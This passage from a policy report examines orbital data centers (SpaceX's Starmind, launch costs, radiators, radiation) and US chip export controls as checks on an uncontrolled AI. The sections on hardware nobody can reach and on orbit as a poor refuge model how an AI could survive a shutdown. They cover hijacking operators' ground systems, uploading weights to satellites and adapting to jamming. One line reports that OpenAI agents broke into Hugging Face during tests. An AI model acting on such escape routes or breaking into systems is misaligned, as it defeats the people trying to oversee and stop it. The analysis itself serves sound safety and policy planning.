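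(1,361 × 0.95) ÷ (1,000 × 0.30) ≈ 4.3

times as much energy in orbit as on the ground, and it needs no batteries for the night.

The chips turn nearly all of this electricity into heat. On Earth, air or water carries the heat away, but in a vacuum the satellite can lose it only as infrared light. Pumps send liquid from the chips to large flat radiators. The heat a radiator gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so a warm radiator can be much smaller than a cold one. Forethought calculates that a white panel would shed 633 watts per square meter at 20 °C and 866 at 40 °C, after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth.

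By these figures, a satellite whose chips used 100 kilowatts would need about 800 square meters of solar panels, weighing 1.8 tonnes, and about 160 square meters of radiators, weighing 0.6 tonnes. The solar panels have to start out 50 percent larger than the chips require, because cheap silicon cells lose around 8 percent of their output each year in orbit.

Today's commercial laser links between satellites are fast enough for inference but orders of magnitude too slow for training a large model. Google's Project Suncatcher would fly satellites within about a kilometer of each other to get faster links. The start-up Starcloud would attach modules of about 40 megawatts to a central spine, which requires a kind of construction in space that nobody has attempted. Until one of these designs works, orbital data centers will probably be limited to inference.

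Companies are interested in computing in orbit because getting electricity on Earth has become slow. In many parts of the United States, a new data center may wait up to five years for a grid connection, and local opposition had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of projects by mid-2025, according to an industry tracker cited by Forethought. A satellite operator needs approval from a few federal agencies and can then keep launching under the same license.

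### Projects and rockets at the end of 2026

Very little AI hardware is in orbit yet. Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites and has run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Others, including Muon Space, are still designing their spacecraft. Muon's satellite would fold flat to fill the cargo bay of SpaceX's Starship rocket, according to Aviation Week's *Muon Space Plans 'Starship-Class' Orbital Data Center*.

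SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to a million data center satellites. An FCC public notice (2026) quotes the company describing the project as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full power of its star. The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on November 25. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 meters long, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026). The American Astronomical Society, Amazon's satellite business and SpaceX's competitor Viasat had petitioned against the plan. Their objections included the risk of collisions and of satellites failing before SpaceX could dispose of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets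 approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

The license is weak evidence that a million satellites are coming. SpaceX has until November 2033 to put the first one into service, but then needs 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions*. Its internet network, Starlink, had just over 11,000 satellites in November 2026. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) points out that the FCC accepted the plan for limiting debris only below 600 kilometers, while SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites higher. SpaceX also didn't have to post a bond, so it loses little if it never builds the constellation.

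Musk's timetable is much faster. In August he said that a space version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which links 72 AI processors, would launch in the last quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028", according to Insider.gr's *Οι πρώτοι AI δορυφόροι της SpaceX με τσιπ της Nvidia θα εκτοξευθούν*. Wall's *The heart of Starmind* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computing platform for the satellites, on December 1.

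All of this depends on Starship, which consists of a booster and an upper stage called the Ship. The Ship first reached orbit in September 2026. On the next flight, which began on November 13, it released 26 Starlink satellites, according to IBTimes Australia's *SpaceX Catches Starship With Chopsticks for First Time After 14 Orbits*. The Ship returned to Texas the next day, and the launch tower's mechanical arms caught it. SpaceX had caught boosters three times before but never a Ship. This time it lost the booster, which stopped its return burn early after a low-fuel alarm. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* notes that routine reuse would also require inspections, refurbishment and repeat launches, which one catch can't demonstrate.

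### What a launch has to cost

In May 2026, when Forethought published its model, sending a kilogram to orbit cost about $1,500. Forethought assumes that a Starship booster costs $60 million to build, a Ship $30 million, and each flight another $5 million to operate. If both stages flew ten times, one flight would cost

(60 ÷ 10) + (30 ÷ 10) + 5 = $14 million.

With 150 tonnes of cargo, that comes to about $93 per kilogram. If SpaceX reused only the booster, the cost would be about $228, which is why the November catch matters. With 25 flights per stage, the cost would be about $51. These are SpaceX's own costs. Forethought expects SpaceX to be the only cheap heavy-lift provider for several years, so other companies might have to pay much more.

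The model's first threshold concerns electricity alone. A kilowatt of continuous power in orbit takes about $1,198 of solar hardware weighing 17.56 kilograms. The same kilowatt from an off-grid plant on Earth, with solar panels, batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather, costs about $5,590. At $250 per kilogram, the orbital version costs

1,198 + (17.56 × 250) = $5,588,

so the two are equal. At $1,500 per kilogram it would cost nearly five times as much as the plant on Earth.

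That threshold is too favorable to orbit, because the calculation spreads the whole price of the ground plant over five years, while solar panels on Earth last for decades. Forethought's comparison of complete data centers is fairer because it spreads the cost of buildings and power equipment on Earth over 20 years and assumes the satellites are replaced every five. Every case includes $25.6 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, which the last column leaves out.

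| Type of data center | Five-year cost per gigawatt | Cost without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Earth, own solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Earth, off-grid with batteries | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100/kg | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
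| Orbit, launch at $50/kg | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Data centers in orbit become competitive with those on the ground when launch costs fall to around $100 per kilogram. Even if the satellites, solar panels and launches were free, an orbital data center would cost only about a third less than a grid-connected one, because the chips cost the same everywhere. Cheap rockets would therefore give an AI, or anyone else, another place to put chips, but would not make chips much more abundant.

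The $100 case is also fragile. Orbit is $2.6 billion cheaper than the grid, but this assumes hardware 17 percent lighter than on Earth and radiators that nobody has flown. The International Space Station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, while Forethought expects at least 175. Panels that NASA has tested on the ground imply about 90. If radiators were no better than the space station's, the cost of orbit would rise by $3.5 billion, making the grid cheaper again.

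Broken chips are the other large uncertainty. In orbit no technician replaces them, so the panels and radiators that serve them go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of chips are lost each year, based on a cluster of 16,384 chips at Meta that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. At that rate, a year's failures would amount to 17 percent of the chips, so the 9 percent must leave out about half the failures, presumably those that did no permanent damage. It is unclear whether a satellite could also recover from those failures without a technician.

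### Forecasts for 2030 and the skeptics

Forethought doesn't expect orbital data centers to provide a meaningful share of the world's compute before 2030, unless AI transforms the economy first. It thinks they could match the cost of data centers on Earth within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, and that much of the new capacity of the 2030s could be in space. In its slow scenario, about 1,095 launches put 4 gigawatts into orbit during 2031, compared with perhaps 100 gigawatts built on Earth by 2030. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are running in orbit by the end of 2030. These scenarios are so far apart that the model is little help in predicting when computing would shift to orbit.

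Canales, who writes about the satellite industry and used to work for Viasat, expects at most a pilot fleet. He compared four independent cost models, which put computing in orbit at about 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground. By contrast, Forethought's most expensive orbital case is 1.3 times the cost of the grid.

Much of this gap may come from different assumptions about launch prices. Forethought's slow scenario implies about 41,000 tonnes of satellites per gigawatt, so each additional $100 per kilogram adds roughly $4 billion to the cost of a gigawatt. At the May 2026 price of $1,500 per kilogram, Forethought's model would give a cost of about $100 billion per gigawatt, 2.6 times the grid cost. Someone who doubts that Starship will become cheap can accept most of Forethought's engineering and still agree with the skeptics.

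SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity in orbit each year, which it says "will require thousands of launches per year". Regulators have so far cleared about 145 Starship launches a year, enough for roughly half a gigawatt. By Forethought's slow-scenario figures, 100 gigawatts would need around 27,000 launches, or about 75 a day. SpaceX must be counting on much lighter satellites or a larger rocket.

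Cooling, the best-known objection to computing in orbit, is a weaker objection than it sounds. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, cites a calculation that a single orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators. That is about 200,000 square meters, which by Forethought's figures could cool around 126 megawatts of chips, enough for a large facility. The panels would weigh about 720 tonnes, or about five Starship loads. A constellation would divide them among more than a thousand satellites, so no single spacecraft would have to carry the whole enormous structure.

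Radiation has had less attention, and Starmind's orbits make the problem worse. Google irradiated one of its AI chips and found the first memory irregularities at almost three times the dose it would receive in five years at 550 kilometers. Forethought relies on that result for satellites at 500 to 600 kilometers. Between 800 and 1,000 kilometers, it expects chips to start degrading within one or two years, even with shielding. Starmind's license extends to 1,002 kilometers. Thicker shielding is cheap compared with the chips it protects, but it adds weight.

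Evidence available in December 2026 suggests that a small fleet of computing satellites by 2030 is more likely than either a million or none. If an AI escaped human control before then, nearly all the world's compute would still be on the ground.

### Hardware that nobody can reach

Computing in orbit is mainly relevant to the claim that industry makes an AI harder to shut down. A satellite has its own power supply and doesn't need fuel, so it would keep running even if authorities turned off the grid, which is Gruetzemacher's most extreme step.

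Operators normally shut down a satellite by radio command. The command fails if an AI has taken over the operator's computers or changed the software that receives it. Forethought calls ground systems the weak link in the security of orbital data centers. In 2022, hackers disabled thousands of modems across Europe through a single flaw in Viasat's ground network.

An AI could also move to a satellite quickly. At one gigabit per second, the low end of today's laser links, a one-terabyte model would take a little over two hours to send. Forethought suggests designing satellites so that a model's weights never need to come back down, which would protect them from theft. This would also make it harder for an AI to leave a satellite, but it wouldn't stop an AI from getting onto one. To prevent that, operators could configure satellites to run only digitally signed software and keep the signing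 key on a computer with no network connection.

If commands failed, governments could try jamming the satellites or attacking them with anti-satellite weapons. Forethought examines these methods as threats from hostile states, but its findings also apply to governments trying to stop an uncontrolled AI. In 2026 Iran jammed Starlink so heavily that more than 80 percent of data packets were lost. SpaceX adapted its system and cut the losses to about 10 percent in some areas. An AI that controlled the satellites might adapt to jamming in the same way.

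Missiles can destroy satellites but cost tens of millions of dollars each. A one-gigawatt constellation would have 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. Shooting them all down with $20 million missiles would cost $200 billion, several times what the constellation cost to build, and would fill the orbit with debris. A nuclear explosion in space could disable many at once, along with other countries' satellites. Forethought thinks the defender has the advantage because it can launch replacements in batches. An AI would have that advantage only if it also controlled the rockets.

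SpaceX is the leading launch company and operates the largest satellite network. It also owns a frontier AI laboratory, through its purchase of Musk's AI company xAI, and is building a chip factory in Texas. To gain control of satellites, a misaligned AI at most other companies would have to break into another firm's systems or pay for launches, but one at SpaceX might already have legitimate access to mission control because the company found it useful there. There is no public evidence that xAI's models have such access, but SpaceX has an obvious commercial reason to automate such a large satellite fleet.

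Having one owner also makes regulation easier, since a single government could order a single company to stop launching. That order might be hard to give, though, because NASA needs Starship to land astronauts on the Moon, and Tokos points out that Starlink's main competitors rely on SpaceX for launches. Tokos is worried about monopoly power, but the same dependence would make officials hesitate in an emergency.

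### Which country's law applies in orbit

National laws mostly still apply in orbit, although Forethought suggests that AI developers might exploit unclear jurisdiction in space. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 100 countries have joined, no state can claim territory in space, but each state is responsible for what its companies do there. Article VI requires the "authorization and continuing supervision" of private operators. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction and control over it in orbit. An American satellite is therefore subject to American law wherever it is, and a court can send its orders to the company's offices on the ground.

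A developer might try to choose a more lenient country, as shipowners do. Suppose a company based in such a country paid SpaceX to launch its satellites from Texas. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is one that launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility. Both countries would therefore qualify, and they could agree that the lenient one would register the satellites. The United States would still have to license the launch, and both countries would be liable for damage if a satellite fell on someone. Their liability for harm done by software running on the satellite, such as a cyberattack, is much less clear.

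The larger gap is in how states supervise what their satellites do. In the United States, the FCC handles radio licenses and debris, and the Federal Aviation Administration handles launches. Tokos complains that nobody coordinates these agencies well enough to test the companies' claims. When the FCC licensed Starmind, it said that judging commercial viability was not its role, and it declined to do an environmental review. Neither agency's licensing process is designed to check which AI models a satellite runs.

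Foreign inspectors would also have no right under the Outer Space Treaty to visit satellites in orbit, though it lets states visit each other's stations on the Moon on a reciprocal basis. A satellite with one of Nvidia's 72-processor systems would exceed the 16-H100 limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, but no inspector could go inside to check.

Inspectors could count the chips before launch. Every processor in orbit has to pass through one of a small number of launch sites, and nobody can smuggle it out of the satellite afterward. Chips are therefore easier to keep count of in orbit than on Earth, but it is harder to check how their owners use them. Observers on the ground could in principle use an infrared telescope to estimate a satellite's power use from the heat of its radiators, but they couldn't see what its chips were calculating. The slow links between satellites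 would make large training runs difficult, but Google's tight formations or Starcloud's 40-megawatt modules would remove that safeguard.

All these rules assume that a state can give orders to the operator and that the operator can carry them out. The rules work even when a company wants to avoid regulation, and they give rival governments someone to hold responsible. But if the operator has lost control of the satellites, everyone may agree on whose law applies and still be unable to enforce it.

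### Why orbit would be a poor refuge

An AI in orbit would be physically out of reach but easy to track. Radar stations routinely follow objects about ten centimeters across, and Starmind's satellites would be 70 meters long. Their positions would be predictable, and they would have nothing to hide behind. An AI that wanted to avoid attention would do better on rented servers in an ordinary city.

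An AI running in orbit would need Earth for almost everything it did. It couldn't hire people, run a factory or earn money without communicating with the ground. Governments could close the ground stations and order networks to refuse its traffic, which would leave the AI running but unable to do much. But the traffic might pass through Starlink, whose customers have terminals all over the world. Cutting off the AI could then mean cutting off all of those customers, and a partial shutdown might miss some of the terminals.

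Without new launches, the hardware would also wear out. At Forethought's loss rate of 9 percent a year,

0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62 and 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39,

so about 62 percent of the original compute would remain after five years and 39 percent after ten. The solar panels would last slightly better. They start out oversized, so after ten years they could still power about two thirds of the original chips, more than would be working.

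These figures ignore the satellites' limited lifetime. Forethought expects them to last about five years, as Starlink's do, partly because their thrusters are rated for only that long. Without thrust, a satellite at 500 or 600 kilometers typically falls back to Earth within years or a few decades. At 1,000 kilometers it can stay up for many centuries, so a satellite in Starmind's highest orbits would probably fail long before it came down.

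This decay would be slow for people hoping to outlast an uncontrolled AI. A constellation that could run 10,000 copies of the AI at the start could still run about 3,900 after ten years if the satellites survived. The number would keep falling, and the AI would have no way to repair chips or make new ones. Orbital data centers could help an AI survive a shutdown on the ground, but the AI would still depend on the workers who build the chips and rockets. An AI with robot factories on Earth could send up replacements, but it would then have to defend the factories.

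### Industry on the Moon and beyond

A self-expanding industry in space would remove that dependence on Earth. Machines would mine the Moon or asteroids, use the material to build solar panels, chips and more machines, and spread outward. The attraction is energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so Forethought puts the long-run ceiling for computing in space at about a billion times the ceiling on Earth. In 1980, engineers at a NASA summer study outlined a lunar factory that would copy itself, but nobody has yet made even a simple component on the Moon from lunar material. Such a factory would face every problem of automating industry on Earth, including chip production and the last few repair jobs, with no technicians available and spare parts several days away by rocket. This is a long-term proposal, and an AI able to carry it out would already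 be able to do without people on Earth.

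## What chip export controls do and what they cost

As long as every AI depends on chips made on Earth, a government that decides who gets the chips has some power over AI. The United States has the most developed system of chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of AI chips and of the machines that make them. BIS built the system to slow China's military and AI industry, not to contain an uncontrolled AI. But because the system has been running since 2022, it provides most of the evidence on what chip restrictions achieve and what they cost.

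### One sale through the system

*Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that BIS has approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia H200 processors to the Chinese company Alibaba. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, but US export controls still apply because the foreign direct product rule extends them to goods made abroad with American technology.

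BIS first looks at the chip's total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for China, and some smaller chips do too.

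The rules also depend on the destination. China is one of 22 countries that face the strictest rules, most of which are under American arms embargoes. A buyer's country is where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so Alibaba would need the same license if its Singapore subsidiary placed the order.

Until January 2026, BIS refused such licenses by default. It now decides case by case for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips with a TPP below 21,000. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. The sale must not reduce the supply for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers. The chips must also pass through the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 percent tariff.

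Alibaba must also have its own compliance procedures, including checks on its customers, according to a BIS statement in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). These checks can be weak. One approved buyer, New Matrix, gave an address in an industrial park near Beijing, but New York Times reporters found an empty building there and the park's management had no record of the company, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. New Matrix's owners have ties to a private equity firm that the US government restricted in 2024.

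Enforcement gets harder once chips reach China. American officials can visit a data center there only with the Chinese government's cooperation, and the chips don't transmit their location. Prosecutors can charge smugglers they catch in the United States but can't recover servers that are already in China.

### The machines that make the chips

BIS controls chipmaking equipment partly by type and partly by what the factory will make with it. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a license to supply a Chinese plant that makes logic chips at 14 or 16 nanometers or below, or memory chips above certain densities. Americans also need a license to help run such a plant, even if none of its machines come from the United States.

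The United States couldn't do this alone, because ASML is Dutch and several other leading toolmakers are Japanese. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2023, the Netherlands and Japan began to require licenses for more of the older equipment, including some immersion machines. In December 2024, BIS added about two dozen types of tools to its controls, along with high-bandwidth memory, which is also hard for China to make.

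Controls based on what a factory makes have a weakness, because a plant that makes car chips can buy many of the machines needed to make AI chips. Chipmakers can also find more advanced uses for machines they already own. In 2023, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, made a 7-nanometer phone processor for Huawei with immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times. This is slower than EUV and ruins more chips, which helps explain why Huawei's output is still small.

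A Chinese company can also avoid the equipment problem by having a foreign plant make its chips. In 2024, analysts found a part made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. BIS tightened the rules for such orders in November 2026. A foundry must now generally treat an advanced chip from a Chinese designer as a controlled data-center chip unless the designer has approval, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

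### Four years of changing thresholds

The first chip rule, in October 2022, covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 312 × 16 = 4,992 and met both tests. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links but nearly the same processing power as the chips they replaced, and legally sold them to China for about a year. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400 but plenty of fast memory, which suits inference.

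The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, sorting countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, countries under arms embargoes could not buy them, and the rest had quotas. The rule also required licenses to export the weights of the most heavily trained closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that the Commerce Department cited the burden on American industry and the damage to diplomatic relations, but did not discuss the weapons risks that the rule was meant to limit.

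The same administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 by requiring a license. It reversed course that summer, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December 2025, President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The government collects that share through the tariff in the January 2026 rule.

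### How many H200s reached China

Far fewer H200s have reached China than the approvals suggest. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August. By then Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China was approving imports individually and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

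In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made public the license figures, which cover Nvidia and AMD chips.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Approved by BIS in the same period | about 880,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
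| Licensed sales by Nvidia, quarter to October 25, 2026 | $2.4 billion, or roughly 80,000 chips |

The last number is an estimate that assumes a price of $30,000 per chip. At that price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the count is too high. Financial Express also reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, which fits a total in the tens of thousands.

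On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason. Six days later Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, regained his job as chief executive with Trump's help, so the halt may not last.

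### The rules in December 2026

The H200 policy is still in force, but BIS has moved to close another route to American chips. Chinese companies could rent processors in a foreign data center, and no chip had to enter China. Under a rule that BIS released in mid-November, to take effect on publication, suppliers need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company with headquarters in China or another restricted country. That is about

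12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The rule counts data centers that share work as one. It also covers chips that are already installed, and operators that were serving restricted companies before the rule have 90 days to get a license. If a data center won't say who its customers are, the supplier has to assume they include restricted companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

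The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports on the buyer, product and quantity. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

It isn't clear that BIS has the power to do all this. BIS used to say that providing computing capacity was a service and therefore outside the export rules. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services but has not become law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that the legal basis for parts of the rule is uncertain, which gives data center companies an argument for challenging the rule in court.

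Congress has been trying to limit the president's discretion over chip exports. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would require licenses for certain chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would also turn the security conditions in the H200 rule into law. The White House opposed it. The committee has also approved the Chip Security Act, whose original 2025 version would have required a way to verify the location of exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances Chip Security Act* describes the approved version more vaguely, as promoting good security practices and new technology. Any bill that hasn't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

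Location checks would be the most useful of these measures against an uncontrolled AI, because they could work no matter who had the chips, as long as the check was built into hardware that software can't alter.

### What the controls cost

Nvidia's accounts give the clearest measure of lost sales. When the US government began requiring licenses to export the H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. The charge was so large because Nvidia had designed the H20 for China and had few other buyers for it.

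The rule on rented chips could affect sales more, but it may cost Nvidia very little. The investment bank Jefferies thinks it could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress expects no effect on total revenue, because other customers are already waiting for the chips. They could both be right, because Jefferies is estimating lost orders, which Nvidia can replace as long as it can sell everything it makes. The restriction would cost Nvidia much more if demand for its chips slumped.

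Nvidia's annual reports don't support the common argument that sales lost to the controls leave less money for research. Between fiscal years 2022 and 2025, China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 to 13 percent, but the company's sales there rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, and its research spending rose from $5.3 billion to $12.9 billion. The AI boom outweighed any effect of the controls. Nvidia might have spent even more on research without them, but a shortage of money plainly did not limit its research.

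Nvidia is an unusually lucky company, so *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a study by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is a better guide to ordinary suppliers. It compared American firms whose Chinese customers had come under export controls with similar firms. The average affected supplier lost about 2.5 percent of its market value, or $857 million, around the announcement, for a total of $130 billion. These suppliers also borrowed less from banks, earned lower profits and employed fewer people. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not under controls, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries.

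The $130 billion is a loss to shareholders, which is not the same as a loss to the economy, and it reflects what investors expected in the first few weeks. Many of the controls in the study also target listed companies, whereas the chip thresholds apply to a whole country. Still, the study found that suppliers retreated further than the law required, which suggests that counting only lost license applications would understate the cost. Retaliation can also hurt other industries. In December 2024, China responded to American chip controls by banning sales of several minerals to the United States, though it has since suspended the ban.

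The most lasting harm to the United States may be that China learns to do without American suppliers. China was subsidizing its chip industry long before 2022, but the controls gave its companies a reason to buy domestic chips even when they were worse. The H200 decision was partly an attempt to reverse this, since Huang had argued that keeping American firms out would help their Chinese competitors. Beijing then restricted the imports to protect domestic chipmakers, so the decision came too late or offered too little. Even if Washington lifts its controls, Chinese buyers now know that it can reimpose them.

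Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. An H200 does roughly 40 percent as much 16-bit arithmetic as a B300, so the 880,000 chips that BIS approved equal at least 350,000 B300s. That is two to six times what the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing is therefore giving up a great deal of compute now in the hope of building a stronger chip industry later.

### Smuggling, renting and Chinese AI

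Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Brian Mast, the House committee's chairman, released licensing documents in which Nvidia asked to sell through what the committee calls possible smuggling fronts, so legal sales may also carry some risk of smuggling.

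Renting appears to be a much larger route than smuggling. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from overseas data centers by the end of 2027 and another 7 percent from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The combined share, about 40 percent, doesn't measure how much of their effect the controls lose.

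Leakage depends on how much compute China would have had without controls, which nobody knows. Suppose it would have had 300 units, and the controls were meant to hold it to 60. If smuggling and renting add 40, the controls have still removed 200 of the intended 240 units, and leakage is 40 ÷ 240, or about 17 percent. If China would have had only 120 units, the intended cut would be 60, and the same 40 would make leakage two thirds.

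Chinese models are good evidence that the controls haven't stopped Chinese AI. Gupta and Reddie point to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1, which their developers trained on chips that complied with the export rules, as a sign that hardware limits don't reliably bound what a country can do. The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek used H800s, which were legal only because the first rule tested link speed. Its success shows that BIS set the threshold badly and that clever engineers can work around slow links, but it is less informative about what happens when the chips themselves are scarce. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

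A more recent comparison suggests that American models are still ahead. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was then the most capable open model at finding ways to exploit software flaws. British and American government testers had it try to break into a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models got to 28.5. Kimi K3 also failed to run code of its choice through any of 41 flaws in a browser engine, while the best closed models succeeded with about 20. The gap can't be credited to the controls alone, because American companies also have more money and an earlier start.

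### When nobody has defined the danger

Gupta and Reddie think the policy keeps changing because its purpose was never precise enough to test. Officials talk about biological weapons, cyberattacks and military modernization, but the rules restrict chips above a certain speed. Speed is easy to measure and license, so limiting it gradually became the objective. No one had specified which harm a threshold of 4,800 prevents, so officials could change the number without showing that the harm had become less likely, and companies and governments were free to bargain over it. The "LLM mirage" of their title is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much compute went into it.

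One proposed alternative is to define AI weaponization by intent and demonstrated ability, regardless of the amount of compute. Government testers would check, for example, whether a model running on given hardware can design a workable route to a nerve agent or find a new software flaw. If a group of mid-range chips proved sufficient, that result would trigger a lower export threshold.

The H200 decision fits their account well in some respects. Two of the main conditions, the protection of American supply and the 25 percent payment, have nothing to do with how a Chinese buyer uses the chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has since suggested Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. A rule based on danger would depend on what a Blackwell can do, which won't have changed by then. The November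 tightening looks political too. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, not BIS, and China's Commerce Ministry objected that it broke the leaders' trade understandings.

But a clearer definition might not have prevented the decision. The stated purpose of the 2022 rule was to slow China's military modernization, yet BIS approved H200s for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies with military links. That purpose was clear enough to raise doubts about the sales, but BIS had no legal duty to satisfy it before granting a license. Diplomacy can also override precise rules. In 2008, the United States persuaded other nuclear suppliers to exempt India from rules that everyone involved knew were written to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

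There was also a security argument for selling. Kessler defended the policy as a way to strengthen the "American technology ecosystem", and the United States can still cut off Chinese developers who rely on Nvidia. This argument may be wrong, but it concerns the same rivalry as the controls. Gupta and Reddie are right that an undefined purpose makes bargaining easier, but there is less evidence for their stronger claim that a better definition would stabilize policy.

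Their criticism of compute as a measure also depends on which danger is meant. They mention that Ukraine uses models with only millions of parameters on small Nvidia Jetson computers, which are far less powerful than an H200 but highly useful in war. Nobody expects a model that small to escape human control and copy itself around the world. That worry is about large general-purpose models, for which compute is a better, though still rough, indicator. A rule based on compute may therefore be better suited to preventing loss of control than to the military purpose for which BIS wrote it.

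### Would the controls restrain an uncontrolled AI?

Chip export controls restrict foreign buyers, so they are close to irrelevant to the most likely source of an uncontrolled AI today, which is American companies. These companies own several of the most capable models. OpenAI can buy as many chips as it can pay for, and its agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests.

However, the government can also use export law against a domestic developer. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Officials can thus stop the release of a model within days, but this order covered only access by customers,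 not training or internal testing.

The controls also do little to reduce the world's total supply of chips. If Nvidia can find other buyers for every chip China doesn't get, as Kress says, the controls move compute from one country to another. An AI that escaped in Texas would have just as many processors to run on, and perhaps more of them nearby.

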